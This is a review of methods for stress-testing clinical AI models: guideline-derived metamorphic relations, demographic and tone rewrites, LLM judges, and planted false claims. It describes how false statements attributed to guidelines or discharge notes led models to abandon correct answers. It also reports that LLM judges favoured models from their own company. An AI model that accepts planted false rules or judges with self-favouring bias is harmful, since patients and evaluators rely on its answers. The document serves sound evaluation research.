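Adjusting the comparison to reduce one kind of error increases another. Cho and colleagues chose similarity cut-offs that would keep 75% of the real faults in a trial sample, accepting that they would lose the other quarter.

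Repeating a test also doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. When Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times, 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the cases they had checked by hand, 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed every time. False alarms caused by a bad change were the most persistent, at 46%, because every run uses the same garbled question.

*LGMT* (2026) derives 20 types of relation from rules of formal logic that guarantee the meaning stays the same, and an audit of sampled reports suggested that few were false. Clinical prose has no comparable rules, so testers need another way to ensure that a change preserves the meaning.

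### Relations based on clinical guidelines

*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes taking relations from published medical guidance. Its framework, ClinMT, has 12 relations for models that predict death, deterioration or sepsis in intensive care. For example, adding ten years to a patient's age must not lower the predicted risk of death. The models read structured data (vital signs, laboratory results and patient details) rather than text, but a tester could write many of the same changes into a note, as in the lactate example.

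Ten of the relations cite a guideline, a consensus definition or an established severity score. The other two have weaker support. The rule that the type of intensive-care unit should not matter cites only "consensus", and the rule about race cites a review of ethics in machine learning.

Before a relation enters the catalogue, Wu and colleagues want it to pass five steps:

1. The relation cites an authoritative source.
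2. Two or three intensive-care physicians review it, and the team revises or drops it if agreement is below 80%.
3. The team checks in real patient records that the outcome moves in the claimed direction.
4. The change stays within what is physiologically possible.
5. The team classifies the relation by whether the prediction must not fall, must not rise or must stay the same.

They have not yet done the physician review or the check against patient records, the two steps most likely to expose a wrong relation. They acknowledge that a relation may not hold for every patient.

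Their pilot tested three models on 61 patients from a simpler heart disease dataset, using five relations written for that dataset. The models ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.849 and 0.900, but they violated the relations in 27.9% to 86.9% of cases, except that one model never violated the relation for age.

Those rates do not show that the models were wrong that often. One relation required a patient's sex to make no difference to the prediction, although sex is a known risk factor for heart disease and many risk calculators use it. In the simplest model, logistic regression, each factor has one weight for all patients, so a single weight with the wrong sign breaks a relation for almost every patient. The weight for ST depression, a change on the heart tracing that indicates strain, had the wrong sign, so more ST depression lowered the predicted risk.

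The relations may have failed because of an error in the data. Wu and colleagues give the share of patients with heart disease as 54.5%, but in the original dataset it is 46% (139 of 303), and a widely used copy has the two labels reversed. If the pilot used that copy, the models learned to predict the absence of heart disease, and the failures correctly indicated a fault. AUC would not have revealed the mistake, because a model trained and tested on reversed labels ranks patients just as well. Catching it would be better evidence for the method than the fault Wu and colleagues planted on purpose. They reversed the sign of every blood pressure, an error that a simple range check would have found. This changed AUC by 0.007 at most, and they report that violation rates shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points. But the plausibility filter had rejected all the negative blood pressures, so no tests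 ran and the rate dropped to zero by default.

### Guards against changes of meaning

Even a sound relation produces false alarms if the program that changes the text alters something it should not. Letting the program swap only terms that a medical vocabulary lists as related helps prevent this. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) groups different names for the same concept and sorts concepts into types such as drugs and disorders. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) used the UMLS to test a model that sorts research articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. Their program changed only terms from six categories, including drugs, body parts and diseases, which should not affect the type of study.

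In a sentence about colorectal cancer, the program replaced the disease name with an acceptable synonym, "large intestine cancer", and with another term from the same category, "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV". With the second term, the sentence still describes the same type of study, though no researcher would write it. However, that swap would change the right answer for a tool that extracts diagnoses. The tester can use a vocabulary to check that two terms belong to the same category, but still has to decide whether the difference between them matters for the tool.

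It is easy to misjudge whether a changed answer is wrong. When Ming and colleagues' program swapped every term it recognised for a different concept and added random word edits, the model lost 25% of its previously correct labels. They also trained models to disregard topic words and found that some of those words were real evidence. For example, the word "animal" helps to identify a veterinary trial. Swapping terms takes little effort once the software is set up, but they report no human check of the altered texts.

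Language models write more natural changes, and a tester can set conditions that those changes must meet. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from a lung cancer guideline, with 92 questions and three levels of change. The lightest level rewords the question in vaguer or more colloquial terms. The middle level adds irrelevant details, such as another illness, but no new contraindication or threshold. The strongest level inserts a false premise but leaves the underlying case intact. At the first two levels, a program rejects any version that alters a core clinical term, a number or a condition on which the advice depends. It keeps a false-premise version only if the original scoring guide still applies and the facts and quantities still match.

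The conditions rule out only the changes they list. One permitted rewording replaces a reduced eGFR, a measure of kidney function, with "kidneys not great". A doctor choosing a drug dose would want to know how reduced it was, so the right answer to the reworded question may be more cautious than the original answer. Chen and colleagues had clinicians check the original questions and the scoring, but they describe only automated checks for the changed versions. They write that human validation "remains essential".

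To deal with the missing labels, GAPS scores both answers against the same guide rather than comparing them with each other. The guide lists what a good answer must include and what would be dangerous, so this method catches an answer that is wrong in the same way both times. Each question needs its own guide of about 18 items. An AI agent wrote the guides from the guideline and the studies behind it, and any mistake in a guide affects every version of its question.

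A third guard measures whether the changed text keeps its original meaning. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models on film reviews, news and software bug reports. They hid each word in turn to find the one that most influenced the model's answer. A language model then removed or softened that word, or inserted a distracting one elsewhere. To check the meaning, they estimated the probability that each version implied the other and took the lower of the two probabilities, much as Alkaeed and colleagues did with medical questions. They also rejected text that had become much less fluent.

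Without the checks, the models looked far worse than they were. Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed the DistilBERT model's answer in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% still counted as failures after both checks. Some of the discarded failures were probably real. In a separate survey, people judged that the right answer stayed the same for 94.7% of the changes that the meaning check accepted, but also for 66 of the 108 that it rejected.

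The accepted changes also need checking, because Chen and Besenk set the cut-off for mutual implication at only 0.08 out of 1. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and it passes both cut-offs. A similar insertion in a radiology report ("a small, albeit malignant, nodule") would change the patient's treatment. The method also takes 4.71 seconds per changed text, compared with 0.22 for simple rules, so 10,000 texts take 13 hours instead of 37 minutes.

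Of these safeguards, only expert review can determine whether a change matters for the patient, and it finds problems that automated checks miss. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message to test whether models would detect that information was missing. Afrasyab, a physician, then reviewed 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable and 7 did not call for a clinical decision, so a confident reply to these was not necessarily a fault.

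Reviewers disagree, as the ten people who judged Moradi and colleagues' noisy samples did. Review also takes clinicians' time, so most teams can check only a sample of the changes. They can then estimate how many changes are faulty, but the faulty ones they did not read stay in the test.

### Errors by AI judges

When a tool writes free text, someone also has to decide whether two answers differ in a way that matters, or whether an answer is safe. Many teams use another language model for this. In GAPS, three models vote on each item of the scoring guide, and their verdicts matched those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time. That is good agreement, but with about 18 items per question, the models and clinicians would still disagree on nearly two items per answer on average.

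Other studies found judges too lenient. Afrasyab had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judge 50 replies to the shortened messages. The models accepted between 66% and 84% of the replies as suitably cautious. Two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%, so the gap depends on which clinician the models are compared with. Judges also tended to favour models from their own company. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model appeared safest.

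*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a related risk: a judge from the same family as the tool may miss the tool's errors because both have the same gaps in knowledge. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but cannot rule it out.

LLM judges are especially weak on omissions. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges found most of the false findings researchers had inserted into reports but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. A robustness test that relies on such a judge could pass a summary that dropped an allergy after a harmless rewording of the input.

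A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs by AI agents working in health records and planted one error in a copy of each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six open-weight models then judged both versions. When shown only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty and did no better than chance at telling the two versions apart. When given the agent's actions and the data from the record, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs and caught most of the planted errors. MedGemma, a medically trained model, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

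Ghafouri's design can be used to test a judge before relying on it. The judge's verdict should change when the tester plants an error and stay the same after a harmless edit, such as adding a trailing zero to a reported number. The results need to be broken down by type of error, since a judge that reliably catches dose errors may miss omissions. *AI Consilium* (2026) similarly recommends making comparisons with physicians one criterion at a time.

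Fixed rules can catch some of the errors that a judge misses. The best result in Ghafouri's study came from combining the judges with a program that checked patient identity, doses and required blood tests against the full record. Together they detected 97% of the planted errors. However, the program's rules cover many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted, so the combination would probably catch a smaller share of errors that no rule covers.

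## Tests that change who the patient is or how the patient writes

Van Aken and colleagues changed the patient's gender and ethnicity as well as age. They averaged each model's predictions over copies of the test notes that differed only in the characteristic under test. The three models (PubMedBERT, CORe and BioBERT) share an architecture, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same notes, so only their earlier training differed.

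The models' predictions still changed in very different ways. PubMedBERT, which scored highest, was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. It predicted a higher probability of hypertension and drug abuse for African American patients, while CORe and BioBERT predicted a lower probability of many diagnoses for them. Doctors who relied on CORe or BioBERT might order fewer tests for these patients.

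Some changes in the models' predictions made medical sense. BioBERT's estimate for urinary tract disorders fell when the patient became a man, which fits the anatomy. Other changes came from too little data. The training notes contain only seven mentions of transgender patients, who were mostly young. All three models predicted a lower risk of death whenever a note contained the word "transgender", so they could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient. Predictions should change smoothly with age, but the models gave 73-year-olds a higher probability of heart rhythm disorders than 74-year-olds, probably because they treat each number as a separate word.

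A tester who compares a note labelled "Hispanic" only with a note that does not mention ethnicity may mistake the effect of an extra word for an effect of ethnicity. PubMedBERT's average predicted risk of death was 0.333 when the note did not mention ethnicity, and between 0.329 and 0.331 when it mentioned any of four groups. Adding a label therefore moved the average at least as much as changing the label from one group to another.

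### How testers make the changes

Most recent studies use the changes below, and each can alter more than it should.

| Change | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | "He is 1 day post-op" → "She is 1 day post-op" | How likely some diseases are, and which test results count as normal |
| Remove gender | "28F" → "28" | Information a clinician would use |
| Add a description | A phrase about race, housing or insurance | The length of the text, and sometimes the patient's real risks |
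| Uncertain tone | "Should I be worried?!" → "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" | How firmly the patient reports a symptom |
| Colourful tone | "My arms sometimes hurt" → "My arms really sometimes hurt" | How severe the symptom sounds |
| Conversation or summary | A case description → a dialogue between two AI agents | Findings that nobody asked about disappear |

Names also need care because they suggest both gender and race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swaps the patient's gender and first name together and draws the new name from a pool that matches the patient's race. As a control, it also replaces one name with another from the same pool, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If the control changes the triage level as often as the gender swap does, gender is probably not the cause.

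*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase at a time to a case and tells the model to judge clinical severity only, ignoring race, language, insurance and housing. Adding a phrase about any of these should therefore not change the answer. The audit also turns off random sampling, so an unchanged case should get the same answer every time. Even then, any added sentence can still change the answer, so the test also needs a control phrase unrelated to the patient's background.

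### When a change is not neutral

An invariance test of gender is valid only if the patient's sex has no bearing on the answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded a case from their gender tests if it contained any of a long list of words, such as "pregnant", "prostate" or "testosterone". The list also includes "ultrasound" and "period", so it probably removed some cases that had nothing to do with sex.

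A word list can also miss cases where sex matters. One sample exam question describes a 19-year-old woman with mild fatigue and a haemoglobin of 11 g/dL, and it contains none of the listed words. That value is slightly low for a woman but clearly low for a man. Changing the patient to a man would not change the diagnosis, which depends on another blood test, but a doctor might reasonably investigate the man more urgently. A word list cannot find such cases because the difference lies in how a clinician interprets the number.

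A safer method is to write cases specifically for the test. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote cases in which the first diagnostic steps should be the same for men and women with identical findings. The two lists of diagnoses count as a mismatch when at least one diagnosis appears for only one sex. This standard is strict because any randomness in the model's answers may also make two lists for the same patient differ by one item.

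It is harder to decide whether a model's answer should change with a patient's social circumstances. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* collected 136,000 responses from ten models to cases that differed only in the patient's background. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing as for the control group, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. Homelessness and unemployment are associated with poorer mental health, so some of the difference for those patients may be medically justified. The ratios alone don't show which differences are faults, so a clinician has to decide in advance which ones would be.

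Tone can also carry clinical information. A patient who writes "I think I possibly had a fever" has given weaker evidence of fever than one who writes "I had a fever", and "really painful" describes more pain than "painful". Test designers can check whether such a rewrite matters by asking clinicians the same questions about both versions.

### Gender, tone and typos compared

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied nine changes to 61 messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They asked GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med to advise each patient. From each reply they extracted three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

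Answers vary even when the text stays the same, so the researchers resubmitted the original messages and subtracted that variation. The table shows how much more often the advice changed, in percentage points, for seven of the nine changes to the messages.

| Change | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
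| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the home-management advice only slightly more often than typos did, and typos more often changed the advice to see a clinician. This is better evidence of general sensitivity to wording than of a specific reaction to gender. The researchers similarly attribute the disparities to overall brittleness rather than to consistent effects of particular changes.

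Colourful tone stands out on all three questions. It also made models more likely to withdraw care, with switches to home management 6.5 points more frequent than when the originals were resubmitted. The difference was 5.9 points when counting only switches that contradicted the clinicians' labels. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other answers improved, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

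Some of the tone effect may come from the rewriting itself. Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote the tone and gender versions, and its colourful versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. It also extracted the decisions from the replies. The researchers checked its work by hand, but they had clinicians' labels for only 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit questions.

The disparities between men and women are also hard to interpret. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female than for male patients, although spaces carry no information about gender. In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, presented either as written or through simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with every change the researchers tried, including gender swaps, capital letters and extra spaces. Because the drops were so similar, they are weak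 evidence about the effect of any particular change.

### Medical students as a comparison group

If rewriting a case changes people's advice as often as a model's, the rewrite may have changed something that matters. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people and models the same three questions in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. The dataset contains 800 clinical contexts, built from 200 original cases by changing gender, tone or format. The 36 human readers were medical students, although the paper refers to them as clinicians. Three students read each context, and none saw two versions of the same case.

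The students recommended home management about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The models (GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med) almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or referral.

That imbalance undermines the main result, that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. The researchers measured stability with mutual information, which is how well an answer to the original text predicts the answer to the changed text. But this measure also depends on how varied the answers are, so a model that gives the same answer in almost every case will score low even if its answers never change when the text does. For example, a reader who says "yes" to 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits. A reader who says "yes" to 40% and changes one answer in five, equally in both directions, scores 0.26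 bits and so appears steadier.

Changes of format had the opposite effect. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation about each case, then turned the patient's replies into a summary. With the summaries, students recommended home management over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often, while the models' advice hardly changed. The students may have been right to change their advice, because the simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so the summary could omit a worrying finding. A model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will look stable under such a change whether or not it detects the missing information.

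### Physicians as a comparison group

*Sense and Sensitivity*, from September 2026, replaced the students with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. It covers 6,232 scenarios made from 1,954 cases: Reddit questions, cancer patients' messages, short primary-care scenarios, and exam and dermatology questions. The physicians gave 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios, with three physicians reading each one. For each of the three triage questions, the majority view of the physicians who read the original counted as the right answer.

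GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone colourful or making the tone uncertain. Gourabathina and colleagues applied the tone changes only to the Reddit questions and cancer messages, because patients had not written the other texts. Their instructions allowed at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence, which made them milder than those for MedPerturb. They then ran five models three times on each scenario and took the majority answer.

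On the original texts, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. The next table shows how accuracy changed after rewriting, in percentage points. The figures for colourful tone are rounded in both columns. "Stable cases" are those on which the physicians' majority view stayed the same.

| | Accuracy on originals | Colourful tone, all cases | Colourful tone, stable cases | All four rewrites, stable cases |
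|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5 | +1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10 | −5 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −16 | −15 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13 | −14 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −4 | 0 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o lost 10.11 points under colourful tone. The losses reflected both too much care and too little. When one patient reported "some difficulty swallowing" instead of "difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test. The physicians recommended both a visit and a test for either version. When another patient described stomach pain after a spicy lunch in hedged language, all five models recommended a test or referral that neither they nor the physicians had recommended before.

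MedGemma changed little, but that doesn't mean it performed well. Even on the original texts, MedGemma and DeepSeek scored below the roughly 84% to 85% that would come from giving the most common answer to every case.

### Is the comparison with physicians fair?

The paper's summary contrasts a 0.8-point change for physicians with much larger losses for the models, all on the stable cases. The researchers defined these as the cases on which the physicians' majority answer did not change between versions, so the physicians' small change is partly a result of the selection. If the researchers had instead selected cases on which GPT-4o gave the same answers to both versions, GPT-4o would have shown no change, and the physicians might have looked unstable.

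The results for all cases avoid this problem. In those results, physicians lost about 5 points under the colourful-tone rewrite, the same as Llama-3.3-70B and half as much as GPT-4o. So under this rewrite, the claim that models are more sensitive than physicians holds for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, but not for Llama or MedGemma.

Even the physicians' 5-point loss may overstate how much tone affected them. The physicians who read each original helped decide the right answer by voting, but three different physicians read the rewrite, so the second group would probably have scored lower even on identical text. The majority view on whether patients could manage at home changed in 59 of 223 cases after a colourful rewrite, but some of those changes must be ordinary disagreement between two groups of doctors. Giving the unchanged text to a second group would have shown how many.

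The stable cases are still useful for judging the models. If two separate groups of physicians agree on what a patient needs, the case is probably clear, and a model that changes its answer has probably made a mistake. About half of GPT-4o's loss under colourful tone disappears on these cases, which suggests much of it came from cases that were ambiguous or that the rewrite had altered. Almost none of Qwen's or DeepSeek's loss disappears.

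GPT-4o may have changed clinical details when it rewrote the texts, and its portrayal of anxious patients may not resemble real ones. Selecting stable cases removes only rewrites that reversed a yes-or-no answer. As Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, two texts can lead to the same decision without being clinically equivalent. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and nobody knows whether reading its own prose helped or hurt its performance.

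The study also lacks a neutral rewrite, in which GPT-4o would have reworded the case without changing gender or tone. This matters because DeepSeek's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit fell from 82.8% to between 59.0% and 61.8% with all four rewrites, even when little more than "he" and "she" had changed. The cause may be something the rewrites have in common, such as a difference in formatting.

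The evidence of bias against women is weak. Most accuracy gaps between cases about women and cases about men were not statistically significant. The paper reports a consistent female disadvantage for MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate on visits where the original patient was a woman. But after the swap changed those patients to men, MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate on the same cases, so most of the gap came from the cases rather than the patient's gender.

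All five models were well behind the leading ones by September 2026, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current products. The test design has dated less, and a hospital could repeat it with its own tool.

### A 45-year-old newborn

A badly made change can produce alarming results. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B, on 150 medical exam questions. They repeated each question with six different descriptions placed before it, each combining male or female with White, Black or Hispanic. They report that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer without a description.

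Their program kept the patient's age if it recognised one at the start of the question and otherwise inserted 45. It sometimes missed the age. In a question about a woman with double vision, it put "A 45-year-old white male presents with" directly before "a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician". The researchers acknowledge that the same text could precede a case about a newborn. It also appeared before a statistics question about a lymphoma study, although that question described no patient.

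MedGemma changed its answer to the double-vision question for four of the six descriptions. Its answer without a description relied on the patient being a young adult. Each description added a second age, and sometimes a second sex, that the model had to reconcile with the first, so the changed answers are not evidence of racial or sexual bias. GPT-4o mini, the automated judge, still flagged two of the explanations for stereotyping. It raised 3,128 such flags over the whole study, and no clinician checked them.

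The considerable randomness in the models' answers adds to the doubt, because the researchers did not subtract the changes that would come from simply asking the same question again. The overall figure also conflicts with the individual models' average change rate of 36%. The two figures should match because every model answered the same number of questions, and the paper does not explain the difference.

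Most of these problems are simple to fix. A tester can edit the description already in the case, discard cases that have no patient, and check a sample by eye. Adding "A patient presents with" as a control would show how many answers change because of the awkward opening alone.

The same study also tested whether models can identify the facts that determine an answer, by having each model make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong answer right. For a question about a heparin dose, MedGemma changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly, and a DeepSeek model succeeded in 10.0% despite 81.6% accuracy on the original questions. Some attempts may have failed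 because the task was impossible, since the program always chose the first wrong answer as the target, whether or not a small change could make it right.

### Studies that found little or no demographic effect

*Compared to What?* (2026) includes a control that most of these studies lack. It swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases and separately made harmless wording changes to the same cases. Each kind of change altered the model's answer about 15% of the time. The paper also repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 experiment that had reported racial disparities in the pain treatment language models recommended. Four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching effect in the controls, so the apparent racial bias may largely have been a reaction to any change in wording.

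The changes are still harmful, because a patient whose treatment depends on a pronoun is badly served whatever the cause. But a developer who finds that the tool is sensitive to wording in general needs to make the whole tool steadier, because correcting its treatment of one group would leave most of the problem in place.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes earlier audits of emergency triage that disagree. In one, swapping gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers across five commercial models. Another, which compared the models' priorities with what later happened to patients, found no harmful effect of race, language or insurance. It did find harmful changes in priority that tests limited to race and gender would have missed. These affected patients of some ages and those with a psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness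 or substance use.

The result can also depend on which output the tester examines. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added demographic details to prompts about dental X-rays. These details changed pain treatment in at most 0.4% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they changed Claude's diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons and GPT-5.4's stated confidence in 45.6%.

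The few results for newer products are more reassuring. A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender. The closest check on tone in current models is Xia's test of six writing styles, where style barely affected diagnostic accuracy, but tone may have more influence on a model's rating of how urgently a patient needs care.

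## Tests that change, remove or falsify clinical facts

Suppose a tool recommends amoxicillin for every patient with pneumonia, whatever else the note contains. Because its answer never changes, it would pass any test that adds typos, swaps "he" for "she" or makes the patient sound anxious. But it would endanger anyone allergic to penicillin. To catch this fault, a tester has to change a fact that should change the answer, such as by adding a penicillin allergy to the note.

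Testers alter the clinical content of a case in four main ways. The table splits the third, adding a statement, into irrelevant and false additions.

| Operation | Original | Change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a decisive fact | Pneumonia, "no known allergies" | "Anaphylaxis after penicillin in 2019" | An antibiotic unrelated to penicillin |
| Remove needed information | A question about a metformin dose, with a kidney function result | Delete the result | A request for the result, or no firm dose |
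| Add an irrelevant statement | A question about a mild rash | "My father recently had a heart attack" | The same advice about the rash |
| Add a false statement | A pregnant woman asks about isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects | "The new clinic guideline allows it in pregnancy" | Still no isotretinoin |
| Alter the answer options | An exam question whose right answer is "Reassurance" | Replace that option with "None of the other answers" | "None of the other answers" |

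The amoxicillin tool fails when the allergy appears, and a tool that always suggests the same metformin dose fails when the kidney result disappears. Both tools pass when irrelevant statements are added, because ignoring them is correct. Added statements catch the opposite fault, where a tool gives weight to whatever it reads. A suite needs both kinds of change, since a developer who trains a tool to ignore irrelevant statements may also teach it to ignore relevant facts such as allergies.

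Changing a decisive fact is a directional test, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide what the new answer should be. Purkayastha and colleagues found that language models often fail at making such edits.

Judging a statement irrelevant also takes medical knowledge. The example of the father's heart attack comes from *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), in which the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) summarises its researchers' work. If the "rash" were the yellowish deposits that can accompany inherited high cholesterol, the heart attack would be a clue to the diagnosis.

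### Removing needed information

Deleting text at random often leaves the question answerable, as Afrasyab's shortened messages showed. It is safer to delete every mention of the fact on which the answer depends, including indirect ones. For example, a note without the kidney result may still list "stage 4 chronic kidney disease" among the diagnoses.

The tester can also remove so much information that nobody could work out the answer, then check whether the model still does better than chance. Herlihy and Rudinger's classifier did better than chance on MedNLI without the patient's history. Flagship models have shown the same weakness on medical benchmarks. They guessed right answers with key inputs missing and gave convincing but flawed reasoning for them. Slight changes to the prompt could also confuse these models.

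A model can guess correctly from incomplete information without being at fault. Doctors also guess from what is common, and a multiple-choice question forces the model to pick an option. If the wrong options are easy to spot, the fault may be in the benchmark. When testing a tool that will advise on real patients, the tester should allow free text or an option such as "cannot tell from this information", and count a confident answer as a failure only when a clinician would have asked for more information.

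### Replacing the correct option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models work out an answer or recognise it. The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's case unchanged. A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should choose the new option, while one that pairs familiar cases with familiar answers may choose one of the remaining wrong options.

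A clinician checked the changed questions, and the test includes only the 68 in which the new option was correct. About a third of the edits did not produce a valid question. A likely reason is that exam questions often ask for the best next step, and the second-best option may be good enough once the best is removed.

Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, with instructions to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57 (a loss of 8.8 percentage points), o3-mini from 65 to 54 (16.2 points), and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29 (38.2 points). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much.

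DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the only two reasoning models, meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That fits the idea that reasoning protects against this change, but the test is small, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

Bedi and colleagues attribute the losses to reliance on patterns, but the changed question is also harder because the model must rule out every other option instead of recognising one good one. People might lose points too, and the study had no human comparison. Another useful control would be to replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", which leaves the right answer unchanged. If accuracy also fell in that test, some of the loss would come from the phrase itself.

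### Adding false statements

In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) compared adding a false claim to a prompt with changing its wording. They used 100 items from each of three datasets: research questions, medical exam questions, and tweets that the model had to sort by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. In one version, a program replaced medical terms with everyday equivalents. In the other, it put a false health claim before the item, with a note that the evidence did not support the claim.

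The false claims lowered the accuracy of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) by an average of 6.8 percentage points, while everyday wording lowered it by 1.8. GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8.0 points with false claims and none with everyday wording. A suite that only reworded questions would have missed most of this loss in accuracy.

Losses varied widely around the average. Mistral lost 12.4 points and Llama lost 2.4. The paper reports that the confidence intervals with and without false claims do not overlap, but in its table they overlap for every model except Mistral.

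It is also uncertain whether the models treated the claims as true. The largest loss, 19 points for Qwen, was on the tweets. In one example, a hopeful tweet about a vaccine followed the claim that natural immunity is always better, and all four models stopped classifying the tweet as favourable. The claim is itself unfavourable to vaccines, so the models may have classified it along with the tweet. The program matched claims to questions by shared words, so other claims had little to do with the question. A claim about intensive-care triage preceded a question about lung cancer survival, and three models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe". Zhao and Yang did not test true statements of similar length, so their results can't separate the effect of false content from the effect of extra text.

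In *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), each false statement supports one particular wrong answer and comes with no warning. The benchmark has 10,932 questions from five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash generated the statements, which vary in what they falsify and in who appears to be making the claim. The researchers tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning, making eleven configurations.

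Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models got 51.5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong, and in most of those cases they switched to the option that the false statement supported. These switches are much clearer evidence that models adopted the false claims than the fall in accuracy alone.

The type of statement strongly affected the results. The table gives them for the three apparent sources, then for three of the five types of content.

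| False statement | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note | 69.5% |
| Stated as plain fact | 65.2% |
| Attributed to the patient | 18.5% |
| Invents an exception or contraindication | 64.1% |
| Falsifies a threshold or reference value | 60.9% |
| Draws attention to a striking but irrelevant detail | 20.9% |

The models were fairly good at resisting a patient's mistaken belief, which might be the error public chatbots encounter most often, but much worse at resisting false rules that looked official. Hospital tools routinely read discharge notes and protocols, so an error copied into one of those documents may do more harm than one a patient types.

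High accuracy on the original questions did little to protect models from the false statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with high reasoning, answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly, but got 65.0% of those wrong after seeing the false statement. GPT-5.4, with medium reasoning, answered 81.3% correctly and lost 36.1% of those. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little but made both Gemini models more likely to accept the false statement, raising the share of right answers lost by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%. The benchmark predates the models released in the second half of 2026.

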